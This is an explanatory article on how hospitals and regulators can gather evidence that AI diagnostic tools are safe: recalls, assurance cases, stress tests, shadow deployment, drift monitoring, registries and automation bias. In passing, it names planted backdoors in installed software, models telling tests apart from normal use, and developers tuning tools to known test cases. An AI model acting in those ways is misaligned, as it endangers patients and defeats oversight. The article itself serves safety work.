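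The researchers also estimated how long devices go without a recall, using a method that allows for these differences in follow-up. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. The annual rate fell by about half after the first year and by about half again after the third, so recalls do seem to come early. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures.

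They then classified each device by the evidence in its FDA summary. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of validated devices had a recall, about 10% of the others would have had one. The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices and likewise found that recalls were more likely when information on clinical studies was missing. Problems with how people used a device were the most common trigger. Devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated 3.33 times the rate of recall, but the 95% interval of 0.97 to 10.71 includes 1, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

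### Why recalls undercount wrong diagnoses

A low recall rate doesn't show that a tool is usually right. A wrong diagnosis can contribute to a recall only if someone discovers it, connects it to the software and reports it, and the company decides that the product is at fault.

Suppose a tool wrongly clears 1,000 scans that show cancer, and doctors later diagnose 800 of those patients. If someone checks the tool's original output for one in ten of the diagnosed patients, and reports the error in one in ten of those cases, the company and the FDA will receive eight reports. Each may come from a different hospital that has seen only one mistake.

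Even a reported missed diagnosis may not look like a fault. If a tool's labelling gives its sensitivity as 87%, users should expect it to miss 13 of every 100 people with the disease. Nobody can tell from a single miss whether the true sensitivity is 87% or 70%. Crashes and missing images are much easier to recognise as malfunctions, so adverse-event reports and recalls are better at revealing them.

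When a radiologist makes the final decision, the hospital may also treat a missed tumour as the radiologist's error and never mention the software. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, although a company might fix a diagnostic problem through such an update.

### Would more validation prevent recalls?

Better validation might prevent recalls, but these studies don't prove it, because devices with and without reported validation studies differ in other ways too.

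One likely difference is the type of product. An AI-enabled device can be a whole scanner, which might reach the market without a clinical study and later be recalled for a faulty part. About 40% of the recall events in the table had causes other than a diagnostic or measurement error, and a study of diagnostic accuracy would probably not have prevented most of those.

How widely hospitals use a product also matters, because more users have more chances to find a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of recall events, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be partly responsible. But these companies may also sell more units or have larger departments for handling complaints, which would lead them to find more faults and recall more products.

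The classification is uncertain because a company may have done a study that the FDA summary doesn't mention. Companies that report their studies carefully may also build their products more carefully. If so, forcing a careless company to run a study wouldn't necessarily make its product as safe as a careful company's.

Recalls of other devices also suggest caution. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls. These recalls were not consistently linked to the devices' characteristics, but they were more likely when the FDA had required a further study after approval. The FDA may have required those studies because it already had doubts about the devices.

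Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective studies, or granting clearances that expire unless the company confirms its results. If the FDA introduced such a rule for some kinds of devices before others, researchers could compare how recalls changed in each group. That would be much better evidence than the present studies provide, although it would still leave out wrong diagnoses that nobody reports.

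## What other evidence could support a claim of safety?

Neither FDA clearance nor a clean recall record establishes that a diagnostic tool is safe. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Hospitals and developers can collect other kinds of evidence, but each covers only some of the ways a tool can fail. Someone therefore has to work out which evidence supports which part of the safety claim.

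### The assurance case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation support claims of safety with an assurance case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The writer starts with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. The writer also records the assumptions, so a reviewer can see which claims have weak evidence or none.

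The University of York has developed a method for machine learning called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: describe the setting, the possible harms and the tool's part in causing or preventing them.
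2. Safety requirements: turn those harms into measurable limits, such as a maximum rate of missed cancers.
3. Data: show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those limits.
4. Learning: record how the team built the model and why.
5. Verification: test the finished model on data that its developers didn't use.
6. Deployment: check that the model still meets its requirements inside the hospital's systems, and keep checking.

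A database comparison belongs mainly in the fifth stage, and even there it isn't enough. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say the verification data should contain more of the difficult cases than ordinary use would.

AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a car's emergency brake and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component, so a hospital needs a wider safety case that includes its staff and procedures. It was designed mainly for classifiers rather than language models. Still, it fills a gap, because regulators devised their existing frameworks for software that mostly follows fixed rules, as Laher, Brackstone and colleagues point out in their assessment of AMLAS for healthcare, *Review of the Assurance of Machine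 Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022).

### A short case for a tool that clears mammograms

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, with two radiologists reading each mammogram. It wants software to clear the 70% of mammograms that look least suspicious, with no radiologist reading them. The top claim might be that, with the programme's own equipment, the software will clear no more than 15 cancers a year that the radiologists would have found. The programme would have to justify that number, perhaps by showing that radiologists can use the time they save to find at least as many cancers elsewhere.

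A large database comparison gives a good first estimate. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers Norwegian screening from 2004 to 2021. When the researchers treated the 70% of mammograms with the lowest scores as normal, they missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found. That is about 10.5 per 100,000 examinations, below the limit. In 12 of the 107 cases, both radiologists had rated the mammogram above 2 on a five-point scale of suspicion, so some of these cancers weren't especially subtle.

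The same cut-off would also have cleared 625 of the 1,812 cancers that appeared between screening rounds. The radiologists hadn't caught those either, so the software would have done no worse than they did on those cancers.

The rest of the case might look like this:

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software clears cancers that radiologists would have found | It clears at most 15 a year | Database comparison, shadow deployment | Rare tumour types, differences from the Norwegian patients |
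| A mammogram is unlike those in the tests | A radiologist reads it | Stress tests, out-of-range warnings | Unusual features that the warning doesn't measure |
| The software gets worse after installation | Staff notice before it harms many women | Drift monitoring, a registry | Gradual loss of sensitivity |
| Radiologists read the other 30% less carefully | They find as many of those cancers as before | Reader study, randomised trial | Habits that develop over years |
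| The installed software differs from the tested version, or someone has tampered with it | It is the tested version and has no planted fault | Known test cases, inspection of the model's internals | A well-hidden backdoor |

The database comparison supports only part of the first row. It can't establish that this programme's patients resemble the Norwegian ones, and it provides no evidence about how radiologists will behave or whether the software will change.

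The last column is valuable because a developer writing a case for its own product has an obvious reason to leave out doubts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides a format for recording these doubts, which it calls "argument defeaters". A case also needs updating. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer tool whose users discovered that the software could classify the cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed.

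### Stress tests and audits

In a stress test, testers choose a hazard and run the tool on cases that could trigger it. For the mammogram tool, they could collect images with implants, surgical scars or poor positioning and count how many cancers the software wrongly clears. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends similar tests, with severe metal artefacts and unusual anatomy, before a tool affects any patient's care. Such tests can reveal serious failures that are too rare to appear in the database. Testers can also check for shortcuts by removing or adding the feature they suspect the software relies on.

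A small stress test can require few resources. For *MedFailBench*, Ozkan (2026), a physician, wrote 44 invented cases to test medical language models and graded the danger of each mistake from 1 to 5. Many cases leave out a vital sign or blood result, and a safe model has to identify the missing information before it recommends anything. Ozkan reviewed every case alone and does not claim that the test is clinically validated. Because the cases were chosen deliberately, the results can't give a failure rate for real use.

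In an algorithmic audit, reviewers test the tool and examine its documents, data and past mistakes. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes an audit method with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The method draws on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Reviewers can question any of the assumptions behind a test score, including whether the recorded diagnoses are right. The main difficulties are that an audit takes expert time and requires access, which a company may refuse to give.

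### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the tool runs on the hospital's own patients, but clinicians don't see its outputs. This tests whether the database cases resembled those patients, because the tool has to process whatever arrives, including blurred images and incomplete records. It also tests whether the software works the same way once connected to the hospital's systems. It can't show how clinicians will respond to the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a shadow deployment also can't directly show that the tool reduces workload.

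*From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. A diagnostic tool could be tested the same way. On 5,882 new appointments, the model's AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in the earlier validation. The researchers attribute part of the drop to changes in the data, such as a rise in prostate scans from 2–3% of appointments to 5%. The share of appointments with no recorded reason, the model's most useful input, also fell substantially over the project.

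A shadow deployment adds no risk for patients, but it can take a long time. If the mammogram software really would clear ten or eleven cancers a year that radiologists find, the programme would need about three years of data before the whole 95% confidence interval fell below 15. Several programmes could get there sooner by pooling their results. Shadow deployment also raises an ethical problem, because the hidden output will sometimes contain a correct warning about a cancer that the radiologists missed.

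### When the true diagnosis comes too late

The obvious way to monitor a tool in use is to keep measuring its sensitivity and specificity, which is practical when staff can establish the right answer quickly. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* gives results from more than 15 months of routine use for three tools that look for bleeding in the brain. The tools missed 15 of 580, 11 of 238 and 19 of 283 scans with bleeding.

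For breast screening, confirming the true diagnosis can take years. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, researchers accepted that a woman had been free of cancer only after two more clear screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. By then, the hospital may have replaced both the software and the scanner. If a patient moves away or dies of something else, the hospital may never learn the true diagnosis.

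Hospitals therefore often watch for drift, a change over time in the tool's inputs or outputs. Inputs include patients' ages, scanner models and image quality. The simplest output to watch is the share of patients the tool flags. A hospital can check both inputs and outputs every day because neither check requires a diagnosis.

*Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, 2023) reports on an AI tool that read mammograms at four US centres from April 2021 to December 2022. The team, who worked for the tool's developer, compared the distribution of its 1-to-10 scores at each centre with a reference distribution. Over 36,581 records, the average correlation was at least 0.975 at every centre, and the team concluded that the tool was behaving as expected.

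A stable spread of scores is weak evidence that the tool was still finding cancers. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. Only 18 mammograms would move from high scores to low ones, so the overall spread would look almost the same. The scores can also change for harmless reasons, such as more older women attending. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* describes a partial remedy used with one hospital's stomach-biopsy tool. Staff track the scores of positive and negative slides separately, so that a large negative group can't mask a change among the positives.

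Drift monitoring is better at catching sudden technical faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's monitoring of 17 tools that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images rather than diagnose disease. Weekly counts showed that two tools had stopped running. Staff had renamed a type of scan, so the system no longer sent those images to one tool, and a change to the computer system had cut off the other. A check of old cases would not have found either problem, because nothing was wrong with the models.

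In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated a broader system at two UK National Health Service (NHS) organisations, using 898 and 564 archived chest X-rays. At the first site, the system raised four alarms that one of two commercial tools was reporting a finding much more or less often than expected. Some of these alarms may have been due to chance, because the team ran a separate check for every finding. The checks were also designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a finding, so they could easily miss a smaller change.

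The second site has no results for images or alarms because the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers tried to extract them. A hospital that kept its records for only 30 days would struggle to investigate a cancer diagnosed two years after the scan.

Overall accuracy can also stay stable while a tool does badly for some ethnic groups, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns.

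Radiologists could get true answers sooner by re-reading a random sample of the images that the tool cleared. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this because the usual audits, which look for disagreements between readers, stop working when no radiologist reads the image. For mammograms, however, the sample would have to be very large. If radiologists re-read 5% of the 70,000 that the software clears each year, they would expect to find about one cancer every two years. Even if the software missed three times as many cancers, they would expect to find only one or two a year. Re-reading the mammograms that scored just below the cut-off would probably find more.

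These limits matter for the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for monitoring afterwards. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring but haven't agreed on which measures to use, how often to check or when to act.

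### Known cases, registries and warnings

A hospital can also periodically run cases with known diagnoses through its installed copy of the tool. The NHS already checks its mammogram readers in a similar way, with a regular compulsory test called PERFORMS. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes how an AI tool read ten PERFORMS test sets, 600 cases in all.

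Known cases, mixed in with real ones, test whether a tool behaves in use as it did in the original test. With an image reader, any change in the results on these cases points to a technical change in the installed tool. With a language model, the mixing also makes it harder for the model to distinguish the test from normal use. Known cases are easy to run once a hospital has collected them, though staff have to keep them out of real patients' records. They can't be used to detect a change in the patients, and a developer who learns which cases they are could tune the tool to them.

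A registry pools results from many hospitals, which makes a small decline in an AI tool's performance easier to detect. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs one called Assess-AI. According to ACR (2026), a language model extracts the findings from each radiologist's report, and the registry measures how often the AI tool agrees with them. Hospitals can compare their results with national figures and investigate the disagreements. The registry covers 12 uses, including bleeding in the brain and breast density, but not the detection of breast cancer. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully taking part and dozens more were joining.

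Comparing a tool's output with radiologists' reports in a registry mainly tests whether its performance carries over to other patients and equipment. The registry doesn't check the true diagnosis, so a tumour that both the tool and the radiologist missed counts as agreement. If the radiologist saw the tool's output first, the report isn't independent of it. Taking part also requires staff time, and the American College of Radiology notes that US practices receive no dedicated payment for monitoring AI.

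Out-of-range warnings test, for each patient, the assumption that the database cases resemble future ones. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026) proposes software that compares each new image with the data used to build and test the tool. If the image is very different, the doctor can decide not to use the tool, ask for a further check or put less weight on the result.

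The warnings add work, because someone has to read the images. In the FAMOS simulation, a similar check marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and 90% of these had a real problem such as poor positioning or an implant. The number marked depends on the threshold the researchers chose, which would always mark slightly less than a tenth of the images. At the same rate, the mammogram programme would send about 6,000 of its 70,000 cleared images back to radiologists each year. The check could still miss a small tumour in an otherwise ordinary image.

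Disagreement between models can provide a different kind of warning. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used a group of independent models to judge how far to trust each result from a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the brain. The method, which they tested on 2,919 scans, doesn't need access to the tool's internal workings. It should help when the tool makes an unusual mistake, but not when all the models make the same one.

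### Is a clinician's review enough?

Developers often argue that a tool is safe because a clinician checks every result. If the tool misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 20%, together they would miss only 2%, provided their errors are independent. But automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer, makes the radiologist more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong.

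In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
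| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment measured whether they chose the correct category, so not every error would have meant a missed cancer. But if a wrong result from the tool raised a radiologist's chance of missing a cancer from 20% to 60%, the two together would miss 6% of cancers instead of 2%.

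Results from ordinary practice are harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results of the German PRAIM study. Among mammograms that the software labelled normal, radiologists who could see the label found 20 cancers in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000), while those working without the software found 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000). Automation bias could explain the difference, but so could chance or the fact that radiologists chose when to use the software.

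Clinicians can also reject a correct warning. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted only 1,077 of the 2,233 prompts that the software's safety net showed them. The study's figures don't show how many of the women flagged in the other 1,156 prompts had cancer.

Readers may come to rely more on AI tools over time. At one of the two FAMOS sites, the fitted trend in readers' agreement with the tools rose from about 71% to 83% over ten sessions. At the other site, agreement didn't change. No individual reader's change was large enough to rule out chance. Luis and colleagues had no true diagnoses, so they couldn't rule out that readers had learned the tools were usually right.

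According to research reviewed in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), showing users an explanation of the tool's answer doesn't reliably solve the problem. The paper also points out that human oversight is only nominal if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to disagree. A hospital could have radiologists record their own reading before they see the tool's. This would keep the two readings independent but remove most of the time the tool saves.

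A clinician's review is a useful safeguard but not sufficient. An assurance case shouldn't assume that clinicians will catch the tool's mistakes at their usual rate. Hawkins and colleagues also want the safety requirements to account for automation bias. The best evidence would be a reader study that deliberately includes wrong outputs.

### Which evidence finds which failures?

The ratings below are rough judgements of how likely each source is to reveal a failure. "Outside tests" means failures that appear only in real use, because of the patients, the equipment, the users or the tool's behaviour.

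| Evidence | Common | Rare | Planted | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | Good, if the recorded diagnoses are right | Weak | None if the trigger is secret | None |
| Stress tests and audits | Fair | Good for hazards that someone has thought of | Weak, unless auditors inspect the data and model | Weak |
| Shadow deployment | Good | Weak | Weak | Good for the tool, none for users' reactions |
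| Drift monitoring | Good for sudden changes, weak for lost sensitivity | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Known cases | Good for a changed version or setting | Only if the set includes them | Weak | Fair for technical changes, none for new patients |
| Registries | Good | Fair, with enough hospitals | Weak | Good, except for errors that radiologists share |
| Out-of-range warnings | Weak | Fair for unusual images | Weak | Fair for unfamiliar patients and scanners |
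| Clinician's review | Fair | Fair if the error is obvious | Fair if the error is obvious | Fair, but weaker as reliance grows |
| Randomised trial | Good | Weak | Weak | Good for the sites and period studied |
| Inspection of model internals | Weak | Weak | Fair | Weak |
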